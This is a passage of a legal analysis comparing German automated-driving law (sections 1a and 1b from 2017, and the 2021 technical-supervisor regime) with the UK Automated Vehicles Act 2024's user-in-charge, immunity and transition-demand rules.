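The government's draft listed the driver's duties but no right to turn away, which was added late. At a committee hearing on 20 March 2017, Markus Schäpe of the motoring club ADAC asked for an explicit right, so that drivers would not have to rely on the courts to read one into the text (Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 101. Sitzung*, 2017). Ten days later the Bundestag passed the act with extensive changes, as Rimkus (2017) reported for the Social Democrats in *Weltweit erstes Gesetz zum automatisierten Fahren heute im Bundestag beschlossen*.

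### What the system must be able to do

Drivers may look away only if the car meets the technical requirements in section 1a, which are much less detailed than those of Regulation 157.

| Section 1a requires the system to | Regulation 157 on the same point |
|---|---|
| Steer and control speed once active | On motorways, at up to 130 km/h |
| Be able to obey the traffic rules for drivers | The system must obey local rules that concern the driving task |
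| Let the driver override it or switch it off at any time | It may suppress an input that creates an imminent collision risk |
| Recognise when the driver has to take control | It must recognise planned events, unplanned events and failures |
| Signal this perceptibly and with sufficient time to spare | A visual signal plus a sound or haptic signal, normally at least ten seconds before the automatic stop |
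| Point out any use that contradicts the system description | It must warn a driver who no longer seems available |

The manufacturer must make a binding declaration in the system description that the car meets these requirements. The function must also comply with international rules that apply in Germany, such as Regulation 157, or have a special EU approval for new technology. Ordinary driver assistance doesn't qualify. A driver who turns away while using it may be negligent, according to the federal government's evaluation of the 2017 act, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021).

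Section 1a does not require the car to stop if nobody takes over. Stephan Kühn, a Green member of parliament, raised this gap at the hearing. The engineer Jürgen Bönninger replied that after an appropriate time the car would have to brake to a standstill and switch on its hazard lights. Parliament did not add this to the list, so the requirement that an ALKS perform a minimum risk manoeuvre comes from Regulation 157, not the 2017 act.

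### Sufficient time and the ten seconds

The draft required the system to request a takeover "in good time". *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), by the federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), objected to the lack of a definition. Schäpe told the committee that some people might take the phrase to mean one second before the danger, and others a minute or two, long enough to finish reading an email. He did not want each manufacturer to choose between five, ten and twenty seconds. Bönninger thought the act could not set a general figure because the time needed depends on the traffic and the driving task. He preferred to leave the matter to technical rules.

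The government roughly followed this course in its reply to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, printed in the *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017). It proposed the present wording, which requires the system to leave sufficient time before it hands over control, and expected international rules to set minimum requirements. Regulation 157 did so in 2021 with its ten-second minimum.

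A system that complies with the ten-second rule does not automatically satisfy German law, because section 1a requires it to meet both the section's own list of requirements and the international rules. The system could wait ten seconds and still leave the driver too little time for a difficult takeover. A conflict between the two sets of rules is unlikely in practice, since Regulation 157 also requires sufficient time for a safe transition.

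Severe failures are a harder case, because an ALKS may then begin stopping at once, and section 1a contains no such exception. But section 1a only requires equipment that *can* signal with sufficient time to spare. This describes the system's capability and probably does not guarantee notice every time a tyre bursts.

### Without undue delay

The manufacturer must provide sufficient time, but the driver must act *unverzüglich*. The government explained this as an established legal term meaning "without culpable delay". The Bundesrat had considered the word too vague and wanted the law to allow at least for human reaction time, which it put at 1.5 to 2 seconds plus a safety margin.

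A limit near that figure would have been harsh, since even the average takeover in the experiments Zhang and colleagues analysed took longer than two seconds. At the hearing, Herbert Behrens of the Left Party cited studies in which people needed between 4 and 40 seconds just to grasp the situation.

The German standard avoids this problem because it depends on fault. The German federal government wrote in 2021 that compliance must be judged case by case. A driver who needs six seconds to close a laptop, look at the road and take the wheel has probably not delayed culpably, but a driver who could have taken over after three seconds and chose to wait until the sixth probably has. The duty also should not force a driver to grab the wheel before looking up, since a hurried takeover can be dangerous.

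A driver who takes over after nine seconds can therefore be too late under section 1b, even though the car has not yet begun to stop. A driver who takes twelve seconds for reasons beyond their control may still have complied, despite the minimum risk manoeuvre having already started.

The urgency of the request may matter too. The Bundesrat's comments in the Bundesregierung paper contrast an impending accident with a speed sign that is too dirty for the system to read. The driver can respond less urgently to the sign, but may not know the reason for the request. It would be unfair to blame a driver for not treating a request as urgent when nothing in the car showed that it was.

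### What someone looking away must notice

The duty to act on obvious circumstances was more controversial, because it applies without any request from the system. The Bundesrat pointed out that what is obvious depends on how closely the driver has to watch. If drivers had to monitor everything, a missed traffic sign and the resulting speeding would be obvious. If they had to monitor only part of the time, perhaps only something like sudden snowfall would be. If they could turn away completely, perhaps nothing would be obvious until every warning light in the car was flashing. The Bundesrat asked for examples in the act, but the final text contains none.

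Several people at the hearing feared that the duty would deny drivers the relief the system was supposed to offer. Kühn saw a contradiction between promising drivers time for other activities and expecting them to recognise when the system could no longer drive. He suggested that the system itself should recognise this. Volker Lüdemann, a professor at Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences, called the need for close monitoring one of the bill's greatest contradictions. He argued that buyers who paid €8,000 to €10,000 for assistance systems would expect real relief. Schäpe accepted that drivers must respond to obvious problems, but did not want them to have to keep some basic attention on the road.

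These critics were all discussing the draft, before Parliament added the driver's right to turn away from the road. That right answers much of their objection, since a driver who must keep checking the road has not really turned away from it. The German government confirmed in 2021 that the driver need not monitor a system that meets section 1a. The most convincing reading is that drivers must respond to things that would attract the attention of someone occupied with something else, but need not look out for them. A missed road sign would then rarely trigger the duty to take over, while a loud bang or a dashboard full of warnings would.

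The system must also detect most of the relevant conditions and request a takeover. The duty to act without a request is therefore mainly a backup for when the system misses something and the driver gets no warning, which should be rare.

Even a striking event creates this duty only if it shows that the conditions for intended use no longer hold. The manufacturer largely defines those conditions. Snow on the windscreen may be impossible to miss, but its legal effect depends on whether the system description excludes snow. The Bundesrat found it "at least very questionable" that manufacturers could define a term on which liability depends, and asked which of their statements drivers without technical knowledge could rely on. The government replied that systems differ too much for a single definition. It did not expect manufacturers to restrict use more than the law required, because this would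 make their systems harder to sell.

Eric Hilgendorf, a law professor at the University of Würzburg, supported the term "intended use" because it is well established in product liability. But he warned that manufacturers might define it only briefly while promising much more in their advertising, and he did not want the conditions hidden in the small print of a 100-page manual. Joachim Damasky of the car industry association VDA agreed that a manual would not be enough and that the car would also have to inform the driver. This matters for "obvious circumstances", because drivers can hardly be expected to recognise when the conditions no longer hold if nobody has explained them clearly. Someone who borrows the car may know even less about the conditions than the owner.

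### Reading, films, sleep, tyres and sirens

German courts have had little opportunity to interpret these terms. According to the Bundesregierung, no car with a system that met section 1a was registered in Germany in April 2021. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste reported in May 2026 that Level 3 systems were still not on the roads in significant numbers. For now, interpretation has to rely mainly on the wording and history of the act.

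Section 1b allows the driver to read as long as they notice a request to take over and respond without culpable delay. Phone use is also subject to a separate rule in the road traffic regulations (*Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, StVO). The rule, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, prohibits drivers from picking up or holding an electronic device and otherwise allows only voice control or a brief glance. It appears to apply to a person using the automated system, since they are still the driver.

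The Bundesrat asked for clarification on phones, but section 1b does not mention them. The rule allowing only a brief glance can hardly apply to someone reading on the car's built-in display, or the right to turn away would mean very little. The ban on holding a device is easier to reconcile with section 1b, because a driver can turn away without holding anything. A driver who holds a phone therefore takes a legal risk. The ban does not cover a paper book, because it is not an electronic device, although it may occupy the hands just as much.

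Watching a film is also compatible with section 1b, but wearing headphones may not be, because the driver must be able to notice both a request from the system and obvious circumstances that require taking over. The Bundesrat wanted the act to require several kinds of signal together, in case a distracted driver missed one, but the government left this to the international rules. In an ALKS car, someone wearing noise-cancelling headphones should still feel the haptic part of a transition demand, but might miss a siren or a strange noise from the car. Headphones that let in outside sounds and are played at low volume are much easier to defend under section 1b.

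A sleeping driver is not ready to perceive, even if the car would eventually wake them. Hilgendorf considered moving to the back seat and falling asleep completely outside the intended use. A person who accidentally dozes off at the wheel has not chosen to break the rule, but may be at fault for ignoring their tiredness. The limit on how long an ALKS may take to detect a sleeping driver does not give the driver permission to sleep.

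A burst tyre is hard to miss even if the system gives no warning. The driver must then take over if the system is intended only for an undamaged car, as any sensible system description would presumably specify. This duty applies once something is clearly wrong with the car, even if the driver has not identified the exact fault.

A driver may happen to look up and see that the system is not braking for an obstacle, even though the car is undamaged and the conditions for use still hold. The Bundesrat noticed that the draft did not require a takeover in this situation and suggested adding a duty to avert immediate danger. The government referred to its planned clarification of the driver's duties, but the final text still contains only the two grounds. The general duty of care in traffic may fill the gap, because the person is still the driver, and it would be strange if they could lawfully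 watch a crash approach and do nothing. That duty would only help if the driver happened to look up, which they are not required to do.

An approaching siren does not always require the driver to take over. If an ALKS issues a transition demand because of an emergency vehicle, the driver must respond. If it does not, whether the driver must take over depends on the system description. A driver who knows they must take over for emergency vehicles cannot ignore a siren they hear close behind. If the system is designed to make way by itself, the siren alone does not end the intended use. A faint siren whose direction is unclear would hardly be obvious to someone absorbed in a book.

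### Fines and offences

Section 1b does not set a penalty for a late takeover. Other traffic rules, such as the ban on holding a phone, can lead to a fine. Speeding is more complicated because it matters whether the driver or the system was driving. The German government gave the example of a driver who is stopped for speeding and claims that the system was in control. The authorities would then need the car's data for that moment. If the driver had already taken over, they could not blame the system for the speeding.

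If someone is injured or killed after a late takeover, the driver may be prosecuted for negligent bodily harm, which carries up to three years in prison or a fine, or negligent homicide, which carries up to five years or a fine. The 2017 act was meant to let drivers turn away from driving without being accused of negligence for doing so. That protection depends on the conditions in section 1b, so a driver who was asleep or ignored a request to take over may lose it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a timely takeover would have prevented the harm, which could be difficult if the driver had only a few seconds to react.

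In its comments on data storage, the Bundesrat also mentioned section 315b of the Criminal Code, which covers dangerous interference with road traffic. That offence mainly concerns acts such as placing obstacles on the road, so it is a poor fit for a driver who responds too slowly.

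## Germany's 2021 law: a technical supervisor in place of a driver

Germany's act on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, added sections 1d to 1l, on vehicles that need no driver, to the Road Traffic Act. The details are in an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022).

The act replaces the driver with a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*, literally "technical supervision"), who must be a natural person. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres for it, but does not have to watch it constantly.

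A vehicle that cannot continue must put itself into a "risk-minimal state". The final text of the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) defines this as stopping in the safest place possible, taking account of the traffic, with the hazard lights on. The vehicle stops before requesting human input, whereas an ALKS normally makes the request first and stops only if nobody responds.

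### Approval of the vehicle and of the area

The manufacturer needs an operating permit for the vehicle from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). It must submit a safety concept, an operating manual and a catalogue of test scenarios, among other documents. The tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people.

Even with the permit, the vehicle may use public roads only in an approved operating area. The keeper chooses the area, such as a network of streets, and must get it approved by the authority responsible under state law or, on federal trunk roads run by the federal government, by the federal motorway company. The authority checks that the vehicle can handle the area by itself and that the roads meet the vehicle's technical needs. The vehicle also must not endanger people much more than ordinary local traffic does. As a precaution, the authority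 can ban passengers and goods for an initial period.

The keeper must also show that someone can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres at any time and anywhere in the area. If this is no longer guaranteed, the authority must revoke its approval. A district with poor mobile reception could therefore be unsuitable even if the vehicle drives well there.

### A blocked road, step by step

Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down lorry and can pass it only by crossing a solid line. If a second lane were free, the shuttle would change lanes without involving anyone. Here it detects that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, so it must stop and enter the risk-minimal state.

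The vehicle then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data for assessing the situation. For example, it might suggest crossing the line slowly once the oncoming lane is clear, and send camera images of the road ahead. The act requires these proposals when there is no lawful way to continue, so the supervisor is evidently meant to approve some manoeuvres that depart from an ordinary traffic rule.

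Whenever the vehicle enters the risk-minimal state, section 1f of the Road Traffic Act requires the supervisor to contact the passengers without undue delay and take any measures needed to make the scene safe. Under the AFGBV, the supervisor must also investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and document the result, before letting the vehicle continue.

Section 1f requires the supervisor to approve a proposed manoeuvre if the data allow an assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the images are too dark to show the oncoming lane, for example, the supervisor has no duty to approve, and approval would be hard to defend. The supervisor can also specify a different manoeuvre, such as turning back.

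Even after the supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the shuttle must check the surrounding traffic and stay in the risk-minimal state if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. If a cyclist is approaching in the oncoming lane, for example, the shuttle must not pull out. Once the way is clear, it does all the steering and braking itself. Its recorder stores the time of the approval.

If nobody answers, the shuttle stays where it is. The rules set no deadline after which it may drive on without approval. A vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals can leave the risk-minimal state only if the supervisor initiates it, so the shuttle would probably have to wait even if the lorry drove away.

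A slow answer therefore does not send the vehicle into a situation it cannot handle, but it can strand passengers and leave the vehicle stopped in the road. Under the AFGBV, someone must remove the vehicle without delay if it endangers or obstructs traffic, and the supervisor can investigate afterwards using the stored data. Removal also depends on people responding promptly, although they have more time than a driver on a motorway.

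### Stopping the vehicle and driving it by hand

The supervisor must deactivate the autonomous function without undue delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. Passengers can deactivate it too. The vehicle then brings itself to the risk-minimal state, so neither the supervisor nor the passengers suddenly have to steer. In an ALKS car, deactivation gives control to the driver.

The supervisor must also assess signals about the vehicle's technical condition and take safety measures if necessary. If a defect forces the vehicle to stop, it must use an emergency driving function. Once the vehicle has braked from its normal speed, this function is limited to walking pace with the hazard lights on.

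After such a defect, the supervisor does have to drive, because the AFGBV requires manual control until someone has properly repaired the fault. The person driving must sit in the vehicle above walking pace, but at walking pace they can use a remote control from within six metres. Someone therefore has to travel to the vehicle, and the provisions on the supervisor do not specify how quickly.

The vehicle can also hand control to a person on board at the edge of its operating area. It must first enter the risk-minimal state and then prompt the person to drive on with increasingly strong signals, such as louder tones or vibrations. EU rules on fully automated vehicles take the same approach. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, vehicles that can also be driven manually may switch between the two modes only when stationary. Unlike the driver of an ALKS car, the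 person therefore doesn't have to take over a moving vehicle.

### Who has to do what

| | Main duties | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Obtain the operating permit, analyse hazards, write the operating manual, train the supervisor | No personal qualifications specified |
| Keeper | Get the operating area approved, maintain and inspect the vehicle, appoint a supervisor and provide rooms and equipment | Maintenance staff need a master's certificate as a motor mechanic, or a relevant technical qualification and three years' experience, plus training by the manufacturer |
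| Technical supervisor | Assess and approve manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle, respond to technical signals, contact passengers after a stop | Engineering degree or state-certified technician's qualification, training by the manufacturer, driving licence for the type of vehicle, proof of reliability |

The keeper can be the supervisor, but only with the necessary qualifications. In the 2021 bill, published by the Bundestag, the government assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future. This assumption is plausible because the keeper must have the vehicle checked every day, starting with a test drive, and inspected thoroughly every 90 days.

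A supervisor with more than three points on their driving record does not count as reliable. The supervisor can use assistants, who need three years' professional experience in transport or with motor vehicles instead of an engineering qualification. The manufacturer must train the assistants at least once a year and test them on simulated malfunctions. Assistants who approve manoeuvres or drive manually also need the right licence.

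The AFGBV's sections on the keeper and the supervisor don't cap how many vehicles one person may supervise. The keeper's duty to guarantee that someone can intervene at any time limits the number indirectly. An authority could also attach conditions to its approval if it doubted that one supervisor could cope with a large fleet.

### Workload, lost connections and thin information

Without a fixed limit, an operator could save money by giving each supervisor too many vehicles. Suppose each vehicle needs help once every five hours on average, at random times, and each case takes the supervisor about five minutes. With 20 vehicles, the supervisor gets four requests an hour and is busy a third of the time. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, a vehicle waits 2.5 minutes on average before the supervisor can start on its case. With 40 vehicles, the average wait is 10 minutes.

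These figures are invented, and a real control room could share requests among several people. But requests are not independent, because a snowstorm or a closed road could stop much of the fleet at once, when the supervisor most needs time to speak to passengers.

The German approach has some merit, because the vehicles wait at a standstill and a fixed ratio of vehicles to supervisors would be hard to justify. One supervisor might manage 30 shuttles on quiet, familiar routes but only five in a busy city centre. Still, "at any time" is a vague standard for an authority to check before the service begins. A maximum average response time would be easier to verify and would let the operator decide how many people to employ.

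The act requires the vehicle to have sufficiently stable and secure radio links and to enter the risk-minimal state if the connection fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it. This is safer than driving on without supervision, but it means that a communications failure also disrupts traffic. If a mobile network failed across a city, every vehicle relying on it would have to stop, and the supervisor could not use that network to approve a manoeuvre or speak to the passengers. The operator would need a second network or staff nearby.

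Supervisors may also approve manoeuvres without understanding the scene. They were not watching beforehand, and they see only what the vehicle's sensors capture. After approving hundreds of sensible suggestions, a supervisor might also stop examining them closely. However, supervisors must approve a manoeuvre only if the data allow them to assess it, and they have time to ask for more information, unlike a driver during a transition demand.

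The vehicle's own check is a further safeguard, but it relies on much the same sensors as the supervisor does. If they miss a pedestrian behind the lorry, the manoeuvre may pass both checks. Fischer (2025), in a presentation for the German Aerospace Center (DLR), noted that reliably detecting people and distinguishing them from objects still takes great technical effort. A person standing in the street might notice something the sensors miss.

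Industry has mostly complained that the rules are too strict. Companies surveyed by the Fraunhofer institute IAO considered the qualifications required of supervisors and maintenance staff too high, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. The digital industry association Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) proposes letting a company, rather than a natural person, serve as the technical supervisor. It also calls the 90-day inspection disproportionate and the daily test drive unnecessary.

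Some of this is reasonable. Judging whether a shuttle can safely pass a lorry is closer to a driver's or traffic controller's work than an engineer's, and the AFGBV already lets assistants without a degree do it. Letting a company take on the role would make shifts easier to organise, but the law should still require a named person to be responsible for each vehicle at all times. The case for frequent inspections is that nobody is at the wheel to notice a strange noise or soft brakes. Operators' inspection records could eventually show whether daily test drives find faults that the vehicle's self-monitoring misses.

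### Many tests, no regular service

The act was meant to take driverless vehicles from testing into regular operation. On 27 April 2026 the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and around 15 bus and shuttle projects were running in German cities.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Momenta received a permit for Level 4 test drives in city traffic throughout Germany, according to *Momenta erhält deutschlandweite Zulassung für Testfahrten der Stufe 4* (2026). In November idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026) announced a test permit for a shuttle called BumbleB.

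*Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) points out that Germany already allows robotaxis in principle, so the law is evidently not the only obstacle. Volkswagen had hoped to put its driverless ID. Buzz AD into service in 2026, but in September *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) reported that series production would start in 2027. Manufacturers also want to sell the same vehicle across Europe, but as of May 2026, EU type approval for Level 4 was limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. German law also requires separate approval of the operating area.

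The tests provide little evidence about remote supervision, because the AFGBV requires a technical supervisor to be on site when a company tests an autonomous function. The KBA can waive many other requirements for a test, but not this one. Test data should still show how often vehicles need help, since companies must make the number and duration of manoeuvre approvals available.

Section 1l provides for an official evaluation of the act, and the KBA can collect test data for it. Without vehicles in regular operation, the evaluation can cover the approval procedure and the technology, but it can hardly show whether one supervisor can oversee a whole fleet.

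### Remote driving

A separate German ordinance from July 2025 covers remote driving, in which a person outside the vehicle takes control of it. An earlier draft, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), described remote driving as another new technology to support after the AFGBV had completed the rules on autonomous driving.

A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle, so a delayed video image or a moment's inattention can cause a crash. A remote driver also cannot drive several vehicles at once, whereas a technical supervisor can look after many as long as few need help at the same time. If the shuttle behind the lorry had a remote driver, that person would steer it across the solid line and have to brake for the cyclist. Under the AFGBV, the supervisor only approves the manoeuvre, and the shuttle must brake by itself.

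## The user-in-charge in the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In German law, the person at the wheel remains the driver while the system is driving. In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) makes that person a user-in-charge once an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, with immunity from prosecution for how the car drives. A company, the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), answers to the regulator instead. If the car issues a transition demand and the person does not respond, the person normally loses this immunity when the transition period ends.

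The Act's provisions on the user-in-charge are not yet in force. Most of their design comes from *Automated Vehicles: joint report* (2022) by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. The commissions held three rounds of consultation and received 404 written responses, according to their summary of the report.

### Who counts as a user-in-charge

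Under section 46, in the part of the Act headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, an individual is the user-in-charge if the car has an authorised user-in-charge feature, that feature is engaged, and the individual is in the car and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. This excludes a passenger in the back or an owner watching from the pavement.

The Secretary of State may authorise a car only if it passes the "self-driving test" in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The car must be able to drive without a person controlling it, or monitoring it or its surroundings to step in immediately. This rules out Level 2 systems, however capable. The car must also drive to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a feature could pass on motorways and fail in towns.

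Authorisation is required in addition to type approval, so a manufacturer with an approval under Regulation 157 would still need authorisation before a British customer could become a user-in-charge. Each authorisation must specify where and when the feature can drive, how to engage and disengage it, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. If the feature does not need one, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey, a job that German law divides between the keeper and the technical supervision.

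### Immunity for how the car drives

Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", so the person at the wheel is not guilty if the system speeds, runs a red light or fails to indicate. The immunity also covers careless and dangerous driving, even if somebody dies.

The user-in-charge's immunity can continue after they take control. Suppose the system has been following a lorry much too closely, and the user takes over just before the lorry brakes. If a careful and competent driver could not have avoided the crash either, the user is immune, because any offence results from what the system did. The user loses this immunity if they kept looking at their phone after taking the wheel and this contributed to the crash.

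The standard is what could reasonably be expected of such a driver "in the circumstances". A court could take into account that the person had been driving for only two seconds, although this is not stated in the Act. This could matter a great deal because drivers in the Leeds simulator needed more than half a minute to steer steadily again.

The case for immunity is based on the limits of human attention. Consultees told the Law Commissions about the "problem of passivity", meaning that people find it harder to monitor a task than to perform it and, once their minds wander, can do little about an imminent collision. The Law Commissions concluded that the law cannot allow people to look away and then hold them accountable for what they fail to notice. Although the technology improves gradually, they wanted a sharp legal line between a driver who is responsible for everything and a user who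 is not responsible for the driving at all. They also thought manufacturers needed a clear commercial reason to build cars that are safe without human monitoring.

### The duties that remain

For all other purposes, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. They must have a suitable licence and must not be over the limit for alcohol or drugs. According to the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence on putting the Act into practice, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, they must also be awake and stay in the driving seat. The Law Commissions' list of remaining responsibilities includes insurance, loading, duties after an accident and making sure children wear seat belts.

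A user who climbs into the back while the car is moving no longer meets the definition in section 46 and so loses the immunity for what happens next. Section 49 still treats them as the driver until somebody takes their place or the feature disengages. They may also commit a new offence of using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, which carries up to two years in prison.

Another new offence is engaging the system when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, for example with bald tyres or an insecure load. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the dangerous state causes a death. Without this offence, a user might have claimed that a crash caused by a falling load arose from how the car was driven.

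The Law Commissions recommended caution at first about what users-in-charge may do instead of driving. They said users should be able to watch a screen only if it cuts out when a transition demand starts, should follow the same rules on hand-held devices as drivers, and should not sleep. The Department for Transport has taken the same position, accepting built-in screens but keeping the ban on mobile phones. Section 50 lets the government change such rules without a new Act. The department has asked whether to lift any existing bans for users-in-charge and whether they need special training.

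### What a transition demand must achieve

Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a transition demand as a demand that the user-in-charge take control by the end of a set period, called the transition period. If a feature relies on such demands, the Secretary of State must impose requirements under section 7(3) to secure five things, as far as is reasonably practicable.

First, anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand, with particular regard to people with disabilities. The Law Commissions had recommended signals for several senses, including vibration. Hearing impairment, which affects about one person in six, does not stop people from driving an ordinary car, and consultees agreed unanimously that it should not stop them from being a user-in-charge. Section 7 sets this aim but leaves the choice of signals to later rules. Regulation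 157 may not be strict enough, because its compulsory haptic warning can come four seconds into the demand, leaving a deaf person reading a book as little as six of the ten seconds to respond.

The transition period must also be long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it. The car must keep driving itself safely and legally throughout. A system that gave the user 15 seconds but could drive reliably for only eight would fail this requirement.

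The car must alert the user when the period ends. Under section 7(3)(e), it must also deal safely with a user who has not taken control.

The Law Commissions expected at least a controlled stop in lane with the hazard lights flashing. A substantial minority of consultees objected that a car should count as self-driving only if it could stop outside an active lane of traffic. The Law Commissions replied that on motorways without a hard shoulder this would demand more of the system than of a human driver, and that a strict rule might delay the technology and its benefits for too long. They left regulators free to require more than a stop in lane. They also wanted manufacturers to disclose data on how often users were likely to miss a demand, the figure most lacking from the published research.

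### Why the Act gives no number of seconds

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not set the length of the transition period. When the Law Commissions considered the question, a literature review for the Department for Transport had found that some earlier reviews described ten seconds as adequate, but that researchers had not settled on a single figure. In response to the consultation, Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested basing the period on the activities the law permits, such as eating, texting or watching a film. Some consultees doubted that people could ever take over a moving vehicle safely without much more than ten seconds' notice. Others wanted shorter periods in urgent situations, such as when a pedestrian was at risk.

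The Law Commissions decided that they lacked the evidence to choose a number, and that different driving conditions might call for different periods. They recommended that the ASDE justify its period in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which the authorities would evaluate. Under the Act, the Secretary of State can set general requirements in regulations and attach further conditions to an individual authorisation.

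This flexibility is useful because a period that suits a motorway could be too long for a feature that drives at walking pace, and regulations are easier to amend than an Act of Parliament. It is less satisfactory for the user-in-charge, who can become criminally liable when the period ends. Someone who hires an unfamiliar model might have ten seconds to take over instead of the 20 they have in their own car, without knowing it. The compulsory alert comes only when the time is up. A visible countdown would help, and the government could require one, but section 7(3) does not mention it.

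### When the transition period ends

Section 48(1) removes the immunity for anything that happens after the car has properly issued a transition demand and the transition period has ended. The Law Commissions saw this as the first of two defences against missed demands; the second was the car's automatic stop.

The user keeps their immunity until the transition period ends, even if they delay taking over. Someone who spends eight seconds of a ten-second period finishing a message and then takes over is still immune for how the car drove during those eight seconds. A German driver who did the same would probably have breached the duty to act without undue delay. The British rule is easier to apply, but it gives people less reason to respond promptly.

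Losing the immunity does not automatically make the user guilty of an offence. Under section 49, the car's behaviour still does not count as the user's unless the user in fact brought it about. The Department for Transport considers that the user becomes responsible for how the car drives, including the consequences of not taking over. On the wording of section 49, the most obvious charge would be careless or dangerous driving, based on the user's own failure to take control. It is less clear that the user could be convicted of speeding if the system chose the speed. Sections 46 to 49 make no special provision for a user who has a stroke and cannot respond, so that user would have to rely on the general criminal law.

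Section 48(2) restores the immunity if the offence results from a breach of the requirement in section 7(3)(e) to deal safely with a user who has not taken over. Suppose the user is asleep when the period ends. If the car brakes to a stop as its authorisation requires and another vehicle runs into it, the user can be prosecuted because there has been no breach. If the car fails to brake and hits a queue of traffic, that is a breach, and the user is immune again.

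How much this protects the user depends on how strictly the government writes the requirement. A car that stops in its lane just beyond a bend, next to an empty hard shoulder, may have complied if the requirement is only a controlled stop in lane. If the car must reach the safest place available, the same stop would be a breach and the user would be immune. Whether a car may stop in lane, the subject of the insurers' old complaint, therefore also affects who can be convicted.

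Based on the wording of section 48, the table shows how failure to meet each of the other requirements in section 7(3) is likely to affect the immunity if the user has not taken control.

| Requirement | Example of a failure | Effect on the user's immunity |
|---|---|---|
| The user can perceive the demand | A deaf user gets only a chime | It continues, because the car has not issued the demand properly |
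| The period is long enough | The car allows six seconds when its authorisation requires ten | It probably continues, for the same reason |
| The car drives safely during the period | The car hits a queue after five seconds | It continues, because the period has not ended |
| The car signals the end of the period | The alert does not sound | It appears to end anyway |
| The car deals safely with a user who has not taken over | The car fails to brake | It returns for offences that result from the failure |

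The missing alert looks like a gap in the Act. The alert comes after the demand, so its absence does not mean that the car issued the demand improperly, and section 48(2) refers only to the last requirement. A user who reasonably believed there was still time would lose their immunity without being told. A court might interpret the section more generously, or the government could close the gap by adding the alert to the requirements for issuing a demand.

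Section 48 contains three further exceptions. Users are not immune if they voluntarily leave the car where it has stopped and it is an offence for the car to be there, or if the car enters a toll road or charging zone and nobody pays. They are also not immune if they deliberately tamper with the car so that the feature works outside its authorised places and circumstances, or know that someone else has done so. If the system engages in the wrong place because of a fault, the user remains immune.

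### Events without a demand

A user-in-charge has no duty to react to anything on the road unless the car issues a transition demand. The Law Commissions reached this position after considering several foreign approaches that expect more of the user. Besides SAE International's burst tyre example and the German "obvious circumstances" test, they looked at French law, which requires users to make way for emergency vehicles and obey traffic officers. They also considered a recommendation by Australia's National Transport Commission that users remain vigilant for mechanical failures and emergency vehicles.

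The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about all of these. Even attentive drivers often cope badly with a burst tyre, typically by braking hard, and such incidents killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. A person interrupted while watching a film would probably do worse than the system. A siren cannot warn someone who is deaf or playing loud music. The Commissions also suspected that a list of exceptions would reflect what the system could not do, rather than what an inattentive person could do, and that companies might use it to blame users for the system's failures.

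Most consultees agreed. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders supported the principle but warned against taking it too far, citing a small fire inside the car that did not immediately affect the system. The Law Commissions accepted that the user should respond to a fire, because this is not part of the driving task. They also accepted that a system need not cope with a meteor strike or a plane landing on the motorway. But for more common events that it cannot handle, such as floods, the system must recognise the problem itself and issue a demand.

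The Act follows this approach by making the self-driving test independent of human monitoring and by leaving "obvious circumstances" out of the exceptions in section 48. An uncomfortable consequence is that section 47 appears to protect users from conviction for a driving offence even if they happen to look up, see the car heading for a stationary lorry and do nothing. A narrow duty to act on dangers the user has noticed would deal with this case, but prosecutors would have to prove what the user had seen, and users might be tempted to grab the wheel whenever the car did something unexpected. On balance, the Law Commissions' rule seems better, provided that authorisation actually excludes systems that rely on the user to notice danger and step in.

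### The authorised self-driving entity

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) at all times. The ASDE may be the manufacturer, a software developer or a joint venture between them. Under section 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test, and must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent. A public register will list the ASDE for each authorisation.

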